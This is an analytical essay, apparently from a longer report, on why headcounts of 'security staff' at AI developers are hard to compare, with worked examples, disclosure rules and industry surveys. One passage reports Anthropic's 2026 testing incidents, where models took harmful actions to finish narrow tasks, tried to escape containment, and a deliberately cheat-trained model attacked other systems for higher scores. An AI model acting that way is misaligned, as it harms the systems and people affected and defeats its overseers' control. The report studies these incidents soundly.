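Two invented AI developers, A and B, show how much a count of security staff depends on which groups it includes. Each has 5,000 employees, and for now no employee belongs to more than one group.

| Group | Developer A | Developer B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information security | 200 | 300 | −100 |
| Insider risk | 15 | 20 | −5 |
| Physical security | 35 | 20 | +15 |
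| Security compliance | 30 | 20 | +10 |
| Trust and safety | 120 | 40 | +80 |
| Misuse safeguards | 180 | 80 | +100 |
| AI red teams | 40 | 20 | +20 |
| All seven groups | 620 | 500 | +120 |

A might run a popular chatbot with millions of users, while B sells mainly to businesses. The security share of each depends on which groups the count includes:

count = sum of the included groups

share = count ÷ total staff

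| Count | Developer A | Developer B | Larger share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 200 (4.0%) | 300 (6.0%) | B |
| Company-protection count | 280 (5.6%) | 360 (7.2%) | B |
| Broad count | 620 (12.4%) | 500 (10.0%) | A |

A journalist could truthfully write that B has 50% more security staff than A, or that A has 24% more than B.

The ranking reverses because A has 420 people in the six groups other than information security, while B has 200. That lead of 220 exceeds A's deficit of 100 in information security and puts A ahead by 120 in the broad count. The company-protection count adds only three of the six groups, in which A leads by 20, so B stays ahead. Most of A's lead comes from trust and safety and misuse safeguards, so the ranking that puts B first is more useful to a reader concerned about theft.

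### Sixty-four definitions

If every definition includes information security, each of the other six groups can be included or left out, which gives 64 definitions. A has the larger share under 37 of them and B under 24, with three ties. The result depends most on whether misuse safeguards is included. A leads under 30 of the 32 definitions that include it and seven of the 32 that leave it out.

Researchers in other fields have a similar problem when they analyse data. Short, Breznau and colleagues (2026), in *Multicurious*, describe a study with three ways to measure something, two ways to process the data, three possible statistical models and two ways to fit them. Those choices allow 36 results from the same data. They recommend a multiverse analysis, which means running every defensible version and reporting all the results. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* proposes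 the same for the choices researchers make when they turn raw data into a dataset. Some rankings already include a similar check. The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (2026), which ranks countries, uses 47 alternative sets of rankings to give a range for each country's rank.

Treating the 64 definitions as votes, which A would win by 37 to 24, would be a mistake. Short and colleagues advise judging each combination as a whole, because choices that are reasonable separately may not make sense together. For example, a definition that included AI red teams but not misuse safeguards would count the people who find gaps in a model's protections but not those who close them. The number of definitions also depends on how finely someone divides the groups. Splitting misuse safeguards into a cyber team and a biology team would double the total to 128 and might change the result of the vote, even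 though everyone's job would stay the same.

A company's figures are more useful if it publishes the size of each group. Readers can then calculate the narrow, company-protection and broad counts, or any other count they prefer.

### Contractors above and below the line

Suppose A also uses 750 contract guards and content reviewers. Adding them to its broad count gives 1,370 people. Its security share then depends on whether they also enter the denominator:

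1,370 ÷ 5,000 = 27.4%

1,370 ÷ 5,750 = 23.8%

The 27.4% figure is hard to defend because it divides employees and contractors by employees alone. The 23.8% figure is better but probably still too high, since its denominator leaves out contractors who do other work, such as cleaners and data labelers. If A had 1,000 such contractors, the share would be 20.3%. All three figures are far above the 12.4% for A's employees, and none can fairly be compared with B's 10.0% unless B's contractors are added too.

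Dividing the size of a company's safety and security teams by its headcount can give a large error if the teams include people who aren't employees, as Facebook's 2018 figures show. Facebook put its safety and security teams at over 30,000 less than four weeks before 31 December, when it reported a headcount of 35,587. The first figure is 84% of the second, but about half of the 30,000 were content reviewers, whom Silver described as a mix of employees, contractors and partner companies' staff.

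If all of the roughly 15,000 reviewers worked for outside firms and everyone else was an employee, the share would be about 59% with the reviewers counted in both the numerator and the denominator, and about 42% with them left out of both. The true figures could be higher or lower, because some reviewers were employees and some of the other staff may not have been.

### Moving a team without hiring anyone

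A's misuse safeguards team might report to the head of product. If A moves that team under its security chief, the security team grows from 200 to 380 without any new hires, and A could accurately announce that it had nearly doubled its security team. A's share by reporting line rises from 4.0% to 7.6%, which puts it above B. Its counts by purpose stay at 200 under the narrow definition and 620 under the broad one.

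The move might still help, because misuse investigators who sit beside the network's defenders may be quicker to share what they know about an attacker. But the growth from 200 to 380 doesn't measure that benefit.

*Facebook's Security Chief Is Leaving to Teach Stanford's 'Hack Lab' Course* (Fleishman, 2018) cites a *New York Times* report that the team under Facebook's security chief, Alex Stamos, had shrunk from 120 people to three in a restructuring he opposed. Stamos disputed parts of the newspaper's report, but it is unclear whether he disputed the team's size. In Axios' *Facebook security chief leaves after a bruising year* (2018), a Facebook spokesperson said the company had embedded its security engineers, analysts and investigators in product and engineering teams and would not name a new security chief.

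The drop from 120 to three was a 97.5% cut, but Facebook's published total for safety and security roughly tripled during 2018. After Stamos left, Facebook still had security staff, but a strict count by reporting line would have given zero because there was no security chief for anyone to report to.

OpenAI reportedly broke up its preparedness team in 2026. The company told The Next Web that it had not disbanded the team, and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety. The team's headcount could therefore be zero by the first account and about the same as before by the second, even though nobody appears to have lost a job.

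OpenAI's merger of safety work into research could inflate a count of safety staff based on reporting lines. According to Chen (2026), in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*, one executive would take charge of both. Counting everyone under that executive as safety staff would include many researchers who work on making models more capable.

### People with more than one job

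In practice, some people belong to two groups, such as investigators who trace both intruders and misusers. If 30 of A's staff appear in two groups each, the group totals still add up to 620, but only 590 people work in them:

people = sum of the group totals − extra listings

Someone who appears in two groups has one extra listing, and someone who appears in three has two. Removing these lowers A's broad share from 12.4% to 11.8%, still above B's 10.0%. Even if B had none, A would need more than 120 extra listings for B to come out ahead. The narrow count includes only one group, so it doesn't count anyone twice, but it depends on which group each investigator is put in.

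A count also needs a rule for people who spend only part of their time on security. *Cyber Workforce* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that government agencies differed widely even in how they counted their own staff. The report defines the cyber workforce broadly, to include IT staff. The Environmental Protection Agency counts people who spend at least 10% of their time on such work, while the State Department's threshold is 25%. Of the 23 agencies, 17 had no procedure with a set threshold.

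Suppose A has 100 engineers outside all seven groups who each spend 15% of their time protecting its systems. With a 10% threshold they all count, so A's narrow count rises to 300 and its share to 6.0%, the same as B's. With a 25% threshold none count, and A's share stays at 4.0%. Their combined work is 15 FTE under either threshold.

GAO also found that some agencies had counted only part of their workforce. NASA's figure covered a single division because the office that supplied it couldn't identify cyber staff in the rest of the agency. The Department of Agriculture reported 89% fewer people than the government's personnel office had on record, and suggested that the larger figure might include staff outside its central offices.

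The figures for contractors were worse, and only one agency believed its data on them was complete. Together the agencies reported 4,151 contractors at a cost of about $5.2 billion, or nearly $1.26 million each, compared with about $147,000 for each federal employee. Contractors may well cost more than employees, but they are very unlikely to cost eight times as much. Part of the explanation is that some agencies knew how much they had paid for contractors but not how many people that covered. The Department of Education, for instance, reported the cost of its contractors' labour but could not give the number of staff.

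These agencies had access to their own personnel records. An outsider who estimates an AI developer's security staff from job adverts and a few public remarks has much less information, and should give a range instead of a single number.

### When a ranking is safe

The range for a company's security share has to allow for doubt about both numbers:

lowest share = smallest plausible count ÷ largest plausible total staff

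highest share = largest plausible count ÷ smallest plausible total staff

A ranking of two companies is safe only if one company's lowest plausible share is higher than the other's highest. If the ranges overlap, some plausible values put the first company ahead and others put the second ahead. *Uncertainty in Ranking* (Rising, 2021) proves a general version of this for statistical estimates. Given a range for each item, an order is possible exactly when it puts the item with the higher range ahead in every pair whose ranges don't overlap.

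A and B fail the test if each has published one figure for "security staff" without defining the term. A's share could be from 4.0% to 12.4% and B's from 6.0% to 10.0%, so either could have the larger share.

Agreeing on a definition shrinks the ranges. Suppose both figures are narrow counts, but total staff and the number of borderline engineers to include are somewhat uncertain. A has 200 to 240 information security staff, B has 270 to 300, and each company has 4,800 to 5,200 employees.

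| | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 200 ÷ 5,200 = 3.8% | 240 ÷ 4,800 = 5.0% |
| Developer B | 270 ÷ 5,200 = 5.2% | 300 ÷ 4,800 = 6.3% |

B's lowest share is just above A's highest, so B can safely be ranked first. If A had another 20 engineers who might or might not count as security staff, its highest share would be 5.4% and the ranking would be uncertain again.

The same test works for more than two companies. Under the original, undefined figures, if a third developer's share were between 1% and 3%, it would rank last whichever of A and B came first. Two of the six possible orders would then remain. Rising measures a ranking's uncertainty by that proportion, here a third.

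The test is stricter than necessary when both companies publish the size of every group, because readers can then apply the same definition to both. If a developer C, also with 5,000 employees, had exactly 80% as many people as B in each of the seven groups, its share would range from 4.8% to 8.0%, depending on the definition, and overlap with B's range of 6.0% to 10.0%. But B's share would still be higher under all 64 definitions. AI developers don't normally publish these group sizes, so outsiders have to use the stricter test.

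The hardest part is deciding how many login engineers or contract guards a company might plausibly have included. Someone has to judge this, whereas Rising's ranges come from statistical estimates. If the range is too narrow, a doubtful ranking can look reliable.

The rough estimates of Anthropic's security share in early 2024 ranged from 6% to 16%, depending on its total staff and how many people "a few dozen" meant. Another developer could safely be ranked lower only if its highest plausible share was below 6%. If the comparison counted only information security staff, that threshold could be even lower, since some of the few dozen may have worked outside information security.

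## What companies mean by "safety and security"

Companies often use the label "safety and security" for published totals that combine several of these groups, as Meta does for its 40,000. The two words are close in meaning in ordinary English, and German and Spanish each have a single everyday word for both. Engineers usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. At an AI developer, "safety" more often refers to what a model does, and "security" to who can get at the company's property. Official bodies don't follow either convention consistently.

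### Four official uses

OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. That September it became an independent oversight committee with the power to delay a model's release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. At the same time, OpenAI published the results of the committee's first review, which covered safety and security separately. On security, the company planned to limit how widely information spread internally and to hire more people for its round-the-clock security operations. On safety, it planned a single framework for deciding whether a model was ready for release.

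The committee therefore oversees people who do very different work, from defending networks to testing models. When its chair, Kolter, described the groups behind his figure of about 200 safety staff, he left out information security, which the committee also oversees. A journalist who labeled that figure with the committee's name would misunderstand whom it covered.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, has a chapter called "Safety and Security". It applies to developers of the most capable models, and signing is voluntary. The chapter has separate commitments for safety and security. Safety mitigations change how a model behaves or how people can use it, for example by filtering its training data or monitoring what users ask. Security mitigations protect the model against theft and unauthorised access, including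 by insiders. If a developer divided its staff figures the same way, its security figure would be close to the company-protection count.

In February 2025, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The minister responsible said the institute's work would not change. Five months later, the institute launched a fund for alignment research, which most AI developers would call safety. A count of government "AI safety" staff based on institutes' names could have shown the British figure falling to zero that February, even if no one left.

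The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, uses "safety" for work the UK institute would call security. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI.) According to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: companies run controls on their models, an internal team checks that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again, and a committee of independent board members oversees it all.

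The accord doesn't define who belongs to the internal team or how large it should be. The text quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) calls for each company to "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work as intended and that any problems get fixed. In December the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model ..." by the end of 2026, according to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

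These two versions could describe quite different teams. Ten people might be enough to check whether other people's controls work, which is a kind of internal audit, but monitoring model safety could occupy a company's entire safety staff. It is also unclear whether the December wording gives the monitoring to the team or only to the auditor, though *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) takes it to mean the team. A company can "empower" people it already employs, whereas "form" suggests a new group. One signatory could put forward 200 existing safety staff and another could appoint ten auditors, and both could reasonably say they had kept their promise.

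Nobody has the job of deciding between these readings. The pledges are voluntary, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no way to enforce them.

The four layers also don't cover the theft of model weights. The first layer lists "cybersecurity" with biosecurity and chemical threats, as an area where a model might be dangerous. A company could therefore carry out the whole accord without adding anyone to its narrow count.

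Companies use the labels "safety" and "security" differently for jobs such as stopping users from getting a model's help with a nerve agent and stopping thieves from copying the model's weights.

| Where the label appears | Stopping help with a nerve agent | Stopping the theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board committee | Safety | Security |
| EU code of practice | Safety | Security |
| UK institute since February 2025 | Security | Outside its stated focus |
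| White House accord | Model safety | Not covered |

The list of signatories also makes it harder to calculate a share. Elon Musk signed the accord for xAI, but the December statement names SpaceX, the rocket company that bought xAI in early 2026. Dividing xAI's safety team by SpaceX's entire workforce, most of whom have nothing to do with AI models, would produce a tiny percentage that couldn't be compared with Anthropic's.

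### Why totals don't show who protects weights better

The case against comparing developers by their safety and security totals has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The label covers several different jobs, and only some of them protect model weights.
2. The mix of jobs differs from one developer to another.
3. Developers seldom publish the breakdown.
4. Therefore, a larger total doesn't show that a developer protects its weights better.

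The label "safety and security" covers different jobs, as its use by official bodies shows, and breakdowns are rare. Meta has published its number of content reviewers, and Anthropic once gave a percentage for "security-adjacent" work, but neither figure covers information security alone.

The weakest claim is that the mix of safety and security staff differs between developers. Job adverts and organisation charts show that Anthropic and OpenAI put similar people in different departments, but not that they employ them in different proportions. If every developer had the same share of these staff in information security, say 30%, the totals would correctly rank developers by the number of information security staff. There is good reason to expect different mixes, since some developers have many more users to police than others, but nobody outside the companies has measured them.

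The mixes don't have to differ by much, however, for the totals to mislead:

information security staff = total × share of the total in information security

Suppose one developer has 500 safety and security staff and another has 400. If 30% of the first group and 38% of the second work in information security, the developers have 150 and 152 information security staff respectively. The difference of eight percentage points cancels out the first developer's lead of 100 people, and an outsider could not detect it.

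We can't tell from the totals which developer has better protection, and it may be the one with the larger total.

### Very large gaps

Some gaps between developers' totals are too large for any reasonable definition to reverse, and the formula above shows how large they have to be. If information security could be anywhere from 10% to 60% of a total, the developer with the larger total is certain to have more information security staff only if its total is more than six times the other's. A developer with a total of 3,000 would have at least 300 information security staff, while one with 400 would have at most 240. If the larger total were 2,000, the minimum would be 200 and the order would be uncertain.

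Some gaps between companies are real. xAI reportedly has two or three safety staff and OpenAI has about 200, and no sensible definition of safety staff would put xAI ahead. But these are counts of safety staff rather than security staff, so they are almost no help in judging whose model weights are easier to steal.

When one company's total is several thousand and another's is a few hundred, the two also tend to be different kinds of business. A company that runs a social network has billions of accounts to protect, and it may have far more information security engineers than a small AI developer but assign fewer of them to its models. The objection therefore supports some comparisons of headcount, but not the further claim about model weights.

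### One company over time

A second objection is that a company's own trend in security headcount is informative even if no other company uses its definition. If it counts the same jobs every year, an odd definition affects each year's figure in much the same way. OpenAI, for example, planned to hire more people for its security operations in 2024. Two figures for that team a year apart would have shown whether it did, even if Anthropic used a different definition.

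A stable definition seems to be enough to track growth in a single, well-defined group, but it isn't enough for a combined total. If a developer with 100 information security staff and 100 people in other groups hires 100 content reviewers, its total rises by half. The developer can correctly report that growth under an unchanged definition even though its information security team hasn't grown.

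The company's overall growth matters too. Anthropic's workforce grew roughly 5.6-fold from the end of 2024 to September 2026, according to EconoTimes. If 8% of its 940 employees had worked on security at the start, that would have been about 75 people. Tripling the group to 225 would still have reduced its share to 4.2% of 5,300 employees, and keeping the share at 8% would have taken 424 people. Both the headcount and the share could be useful, since some security work grows with the number of staff and some doesn't, so a company that publishes one should publish the other.

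Definitions also change. When this happens in accounting, accountants recalculate earlier years on the new basis, and a developer could do the same with its staff figures. If it started counting misuse investigators as security staff in 2026, it could publish the 2025 figure both with and without them.

### Work that is both safety and security

The third objection is that the label rightly joins the two words, because the work overlaps. Anthropic's account of its 2026 testing incidents supports this. Anthropic described them both as "a failure of operational security" and as two alignment problems. The alignment problems were motivated reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to preserve what it already believes, and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

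The company responded in both areas. It moved its riskiest internal hacking tests to better-isolated systems and built a classifier that blocks a model's attempts to escape. It also studied how training can teach a model to cheat, by deliberately training one on 80 tasks where cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model was more willing to attack other systems for a high score than Anthropic had seen in its public models.

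Some measures serve both safety and security. During its security push in the spring, Anthropic set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. That makes it harder for a thief to send out a model's weights and for a model to reach systems it shouldn't. Anthropic now treats its own models breaking out of its systems as a security risk, alongside theft.

Safety and security work overlap, and the overlap will probably grow as developers give AI agents more to do, but the totals still aren't comparable. An engineer who isolates networks and a researcher who studies why models cheat may both make another incident less likely, but they can't do each other's jobs, so hiring more of one doesn't make up for a shortage of the other. Many people in a broad total do work that doesn't overlap with security. Reviewing conversations about self-harm, for example, doesn't help prevent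 theft or contain models.

Anthropic's account also shows that the word "security" can mislead. The company wrote that its internal security posture did not contribute to the incidents it reported on 30 July, which took place in another organisation's test environment. Operational security could therefore fail without a failure of Anthropic's internal security. The company's security headcount would have been a poor guide to how likely such incidents were, because it largely counted people who worked on something else.

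Under the main-duty rule, the engineer who blocks outgoing traffic would count as information security staff, and the developer could note separately that the work also keeps models contained.

### What reporting rules require

Public companies in the United States have to disclose some information about their employees and their cybersecurity, but the two sets of rules don't overlap. Regulation S-K, which governs much of the written part of a company's filings, requires a company to describe its "human capital resources", including the number of people it employs, and any measures it uses to manage its workforce, where these are material to understanding the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chose not to define human capital or to require a breakdown by type of job.

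Cybersecurity rules the SEC added in 2023 require a company's annual report to describe how the company identifies and manages serious cyber risks, whether it uses outside assessors, and how its board oversees those risks. The report must also name the management positions or committees responsible and describe their expertise. If a company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material, it must report the incident within four business days of that decision.

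These rules concern threats to a company's own information systems, so the work they cover is close to the narrow count's definition of information security. But they don't require companies to disclose how many people do that work. A company with 300 security engineers and one with 30 could write almost identical descriptions, both saying that a qualified security chief reports regularly to the board.

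The EU code of practice comes closer to addressing staffing. Under its "Safety and Security" chapter, a developer assigns responsibility for managing serious risks at every level of the organisation and gives those people appropriate resources, including staff, money, information and computing power. The code sets no minimum and doesn't require developers to publish a headcount. "Appropriate" is a reasonable standard for a regulator that can question a company in private, but it gives outsiders no figures to compare.

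The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms, such as Facebook and YouTube, to publish how many people they devote to content moderation, broken down by the EU's official languages. They must also describe the moderators' qualifications, training and support. The law defines content moderation, which makes it harder for a platform to count unrelated jobs.

Even under this rule, adding up the figures for each language may not give an accurate total, because a moderator who works in both German and Dutch can be counted twice. The rule also covers only content moderation, the part of "safety and security" that has least to do with model weights. A company that trains AI models and also runs a large platform may therefore have to publish how many people moderate posts in Dutch, but not how many protect its most valuable models.

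Companies can count tens of thousands of moderators by language, even though contractors employ many of them. Counting a few hundred security staff by function would be a smaller task, so detailed staff figures are practical.

### Anthropic's share-sale filing

Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public, and on 26 October it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which investors use to judge the business. The cover describes a trust whose members have expertise in "AI safety, national security, public policy, and social enterprise". Safety and security are separate fields in this list, and security here means the security of a country rather than of a company's computers.

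The filing's figure of about 5,300 employees covers the whole company. EconoTimes does not break the figure down by function in its account of the filing, and no published report appears to quote a number of security staff from the filing.

Spending figures can't substitute for a count of security staff. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic's personnel expenses in the first half of 2026 were $3.152 billion, up 486% from a year earlier. Pay in shares made up $1.9 billion of the roughly $2.6 billion increase. Anthropic linked the rise to its growing headcount, but the cost of share-based pay also depends on the value of the shares, so headcount didn't necessarily grow as fast as expenses. EconoTimes also reported that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, nearly three times its personnel expenses. Some of that presumably pays for the AI agents that do security work.

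A conventional breakdown of staff by function might not have helped much either. Companies that give one in such filings tend to use broad categories such as research and development, sales and marketing, and administration. Security engineers could be counted under research and development or administration, with nothing to identify them as security staff.

The SEC's cybersecurity rules apply to annual reports, not to the form for a first share sale. As a listed company, Anthropic would have to describe how it manages cyber risk and who is responsible, but it could still leave out the size of the team. The risk warnings in its prospectus do distinguish between safety and security. In a passage quoted by Duball, the company warned that "errors, misalignment, or security exploits may result in real-world consequences". Staff figures divided the same way would be more useful than a combined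 total.

### What a comparable disclosure would need

A comparable disclosure would fit on one page. The table below lists its fields, with entries for developer A, the invented company from the earlier examples.

| Field | Entry for developer A | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Company covered | A and its subsidiaries, with no parent company | Dividing an AI unit's staff by a parent's workforce |
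| Date and unit | 31 December, number of people | Mixing dates, or people with full-time equivalents |
| All employees | 5,000 | Using an old total as the denominator |
| Information security | 200 | Hiding the narrow count in a larger figure |
| Other company protection | Insider risk 15, physical security 35, security compliance 30 | Missing people who would stop a spy |
| Work on users and models | Trust and safety 120, misuse safeguards 180, AI red teams 40 | Treating rule enforcement as protection of weights |
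| Rule for mixed jobs | One group per person, by main duty | Counting people twice |
| Contractors | 750 guards and content reviewers, not included above | Adding contractors to the numerator only |
| Staff on loan | None | Treating a temporary push as permanent growth |
| Security chief's department | 200 people | Mistaking a reorganisation for hiring |
| Changes in definition | None since last year | Reading a new definition as a trend |

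A company that belongs to a larger group would also need to list its estimated share of the parent's central security staff. It should explain how it made the estimate, since that could easily be the least certain number on the page.

Developers might object that this would help attackers. A spy who saw only three people listed in insider risk, for instance, would know where to try first. The concern is fair for small teams, which a developer could merge or report as ranges. Ranges would often be precise enough. If A reported 200 to 249 information security staff and B reported 300 to 349, each with 5,000 employees, their shares would be 4.0% to 5.0% and 6.0% to 7.0%. A reader could still rank B first, and an attacker would learn little beyond what they could already infer from job adverts.

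Someone independent should check the figures, because a company that wants to look careful has a reason to count borderline jobs as safety or security work. The outside auditors required by the White House accord could do this, although their task is to assess controls on models, not to count staff. The accord is as vague about these auditors as it is about internal teams. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points undefined. She also recommends that every assessment report state its scope and limits clearly, which would be just as useful for a headcount.

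The six signatories could begin with the internal teams they have promised by the end of December. Each could publish how many people are on its team, whether they worked on safety before, what share of their time the job takes, and whether they run the controls or only check them. If a developer added only one more number, the most useful would be its count of information security staff on a stated date, alongside its total number of employees that day.

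## Comparing AI developers with other sectors

A staffing benchmark is a survey that lets a company compare its security team with other companies' teams. The organisers ask hundreds of security chiefs how many staff they have, then publish averages or medians, often as a ratio to IT staff. There are too few large AI developers for a benchmark of their own, so anyone who wants an outside comparison has to use figures from other sectors, such as banks, retailers or power companies. The comparison only works if the survey and the AI developer count the same kinds of people as security staff.

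### What the surveys count

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes its survey questions, which makes its survey easier to check than most. The latest edition, *NIS Investments 2025* (Philippou, Komzaite-Kraujale and Skritaite, 2025), is based on phone interviews with people at 1,080 organisations across all 27 member states. The organisations work in sectors that EU law treats as highly critical, such as energy, banking and health, and 83% are large enterprises. Information security staff made up 10.6% of their IT staff in 2024, the lowest share ENISA has found.

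In the survey data, Philippou and colleagues record that interviewers asked each organisation for its "estimated number of Information Security FTEs for 2024 including internal staff and contractors", and asked about IT staff in the same way. Contractors are therefore included in both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio of security staff to IT staff.

ENISA's survey question does not specify whether to count physical security, compliance or fraud staff. ENISA defines information security as the activities, staff and resources dedicated to protecting an organisation's information systems and digital assets. That definition presumably excludes guards and includes security compliance staff, but it is unclear whether it covers a bank's fraud team. Respondents had to decide for themselves whom to count, and ENISA accepted rough estimates.

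A falling share doesn't necessarily mean that organisations are cutting security staff. The share had already dropped from 11.9% to 11.1% in the previous edition, ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*. Philippou and colleagues attribute the latest fall mostly to IT teams growing faster than security teams. If a company with 10 security staff among 90 IT staff hires four more people to run its databases, its share falls from 11.1% to 10.6% even though it has lost no security staff. ENISA also surveys a different set of organisations each year, so some of the change may come from the sample.

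IANS, a US research firm, runs a yearly survey of CISOs with the recruitment company Artico Search. The newest edition came out in September 2026 and covers 500 US security executives (Muncaster, 2026, *AI the Top Priority for New Spend as Cyber Budgets Flatline*). Its published findings are mainly about money. Staff took 37% of the average security budget, down from 39% a year earlier (Hinton, 2026, *AI Security Spending Takes Priority. Most Budgets Stay Flat Or Shrink*). The average budget grew by 5%, so the smaller share doesn't mean companies spent less on staff.

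The previous edition, IANS's *2025 Security Budget Summary Report* (2025), is more useful for team sizes. It draws on 587 CISOs, 88% of them in the United States, and counts both employees and the average number of independent contractors. Teams grew by 7% on average that year. The summary lists governance, risk and compliance among the functions that security software budgets pay for, so compliance staff probably count as security staff, but it doesn't mention physical security or fraud.

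The summary gives no ratio of security staff to IT staff. It puts security at 10.9% of the IT budget. The corresponding ENISA figure is 9%; ENISA's 10.6% is a share of staff.

Another survey shows that security headcounts can cover different kinds of staff even within one sector. RH-ISAC's *CISO Benchmark 2026* (2026), from an association through which retailers and hotels share information about threats, asked 201 CISOs how many full-time equivalents and contractors were on their security teams. It also asked what the CISOs were responsible for. About 83% were responsible for governance, risk and compliance, 30% for IT infrastructure, 29% for fraud and 12% for physical security.

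The sample is also heavily skewed toward member companies. Of the 335 members, 193 took part, compared with eight of the 300 non-members invited. Companies that join a group to share threat information may well take security more seriously than their competitors.

In corporate security, the word "security" means something different again. Security Magazine's *2025 Security Benchmark Report* (2025) listed 36 possible responsibilities of a security department, and the one participants reported most often was protecting assets and facilities. An older corporate security benchmark, reported by Security Magazine (2021), found one security employee for every 93 employees, or about 1.1%. Many of the people counted in that figure may be guards, which someone looking for the security share of a typical company could miss.

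| Survey | Physical security | Compliance | Fraud | Contractors | Staffing result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENISA, 2025 | Not mentioned, probably out | Not mentioned, probably in | Not mentioned | Included, also in the IT total | 10.6% of IT staff |
| IANS and Artico, 2025 | Not named | Probably in | Not named | Independent contractors included | Teams grew 7% |
| RH-ISAC, 2026 | 12% of CISOs responsible | 83% of CISOs responsible | 29% of CISOs responsible | Included | Team sizes by company revenue |

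Banks take part in ENISA's survey, and financial services and fintech companies made up 21% of the IANS sample in 2025. Technology companies made up another 21% and are probably the closest match for an AI developer in either survey.

### Job classifications

In surveys, each company decides who counts as security staff, while job classifications are meant to define this in advance by describing the work.

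The best-known workforce framework for cybersecurity is the NICE framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. It divides the field into work roles, each with a list of tasks and the knowledge and skills they require. A role isn't the same as a job, because one person at a small company might fill four roles, while a large company might have 40 people in a single role. Counting the roles a company has filled therefore doesn't give its headcount.

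The 2025 version sorts its roles into five categories: oversight and governance, design and development, implementation and operation, protection and defence, and investigation. The roles include incident response and insider threat analysis, but also systems administration, technical support and legal advice on cybersecurity. A laptop administrator who replaces broken screens could therefore have a place in the framework without being security staff by purpose.

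Official statistics use much narrower categories. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 183,000 "information security analysts" in 2024. CyberSeek, a website produced by the trade association CompTIA and the data company Lightcast with support from the NICE programme, put the country's cybersecurity workforce that year at more than 1.2 million, more than six times as many.

Most of the gap comes from people who do security work under another occupation. Government statisticians assign each worker to one occupation, so a network engineer who spends a third of the week on firewalls is counted only as a network engineer. CyberSeek also includes people in other occupations whose jobs require cybersecurity skills, such as systems administrators and software developers.

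The official category even leaves out some full-time specialists. O*NET, the US Labor Department's occupational database, puts information security engineers and penetration testers (people paid to break into systems to find weaknesses) under "computer occupations, all other". Anthropic advertises many of its security jobs as engineering jobs, so the official category could miss much of its security department. CyberSeek's approach would probably include those engineers, but also the login engineer on the infrastructure team and many others whom a count by reporting line would leave out.

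Both totals are valid, but the smaller one counts a single occupation and the larger one estimates how many workers need security skills. Neither is a benchmark for a single company, because the statistics cover industries and regions rather than individual employers, and official industry codes don't separate AI developers from other software companies.

#### Misuse safeguards and AI red teams

None of these schemes has a proper place for misuse safeguards staff. The nearest NICE roles are threat analysis and cybercrime investigation, which would suit an investigator who tracks a hacking group through its accounts with an AI developer, but not a colleague who decides what a model may say about explosives. In the retail survey, the nearest equivalent is fraud, which also involves watching customers for signs of abuse, and most of the CISOs weren't responsible for it.

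AI red teams fit only partly into the NICE framework. A red team member who attacks the company's network could go under its vulnerability analysis role, and perhaps someone who tries prompt injection against the company's internal agents could too. A biologist who tests whether a model gives useful advice on growing a virus has no matching role. The framework includes AI security as an area of knowledge that people in many roles may need.

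A developer's broad count isn't comparable to ENISA's 10.6%, because it includes whole departments that a power company doesn't have and that ENISA didn't ask about. Of the three counts, only the narrow one comes close to matching what these surveys measure.

### The same staff over different totals

Even with matching numerators, the choice of denominator can decide which company looks better staffed. Take an invented bank with 500 information security staff, 5,000 IT staff (including the 500) and 50,000 employees:

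500 ÷ 5,000 = 10% of IT staff

500 ÷ 50,000 = 1% of all staff

Both are correct, and a headline could use either. Whether the IT total includes security staff makes a smaller difference. If the bank leaves them out, its share of IT rises from 10% to 11.1% (500 ÷ 4,500). That increase of 1.1 percentage points is more than twice the latest fall in ENISA's figure.

At a bank, nearly everyone who writes or runs software works in IT, because software supports the business of lending and taking deposits. An AI developer's business is software itself, so the engineers who train models and build products usually belong to research or product departments, and "IT" may mean only the people who look after laptops, email and office networks.

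Developer A, the invented company with 5,000 employees and 200 information security staff, might have 400 people in its IT department, including those 200, and 3,000 engineers and researchers outside it.

| Denominator | Bank | Developer A | Higher share |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT staff | 500 ÷ 5,000 = 10% | 200 ÷ 400 = 50% | Developer A |
| IT staff plus engineers and researchers elsewhere | 500 ÷ 5,000 = 10% | 200 ÷ 3,400 = 5.9% | Bank |
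| All staff | 500 ÷ 50,000 = 1% | 200 ÷ 5,000 = 4% | Developer A |

The 50% figure is almost meaningless because A's security staff protect the work of all 3,400 technical people, and dividing by 400 leaves out most of that work. The middle row is the fairest of the three for comparing how much technical activity each security employee has to cover, and it puts the bank ahead. But it requires deciding which researchers count as technical staff, and AI developers don't normally publish their number of technical staff. The share of all staff is the easiest to calculate from outside the company, but it favors A because most of the bank's employees don't build or run computer systems.

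### Why equal ratios need not mean equal protection

Even if someone solved all of these problems and found that a bank and an AI developer had the same share of security staff, the two might not be equally well protected.

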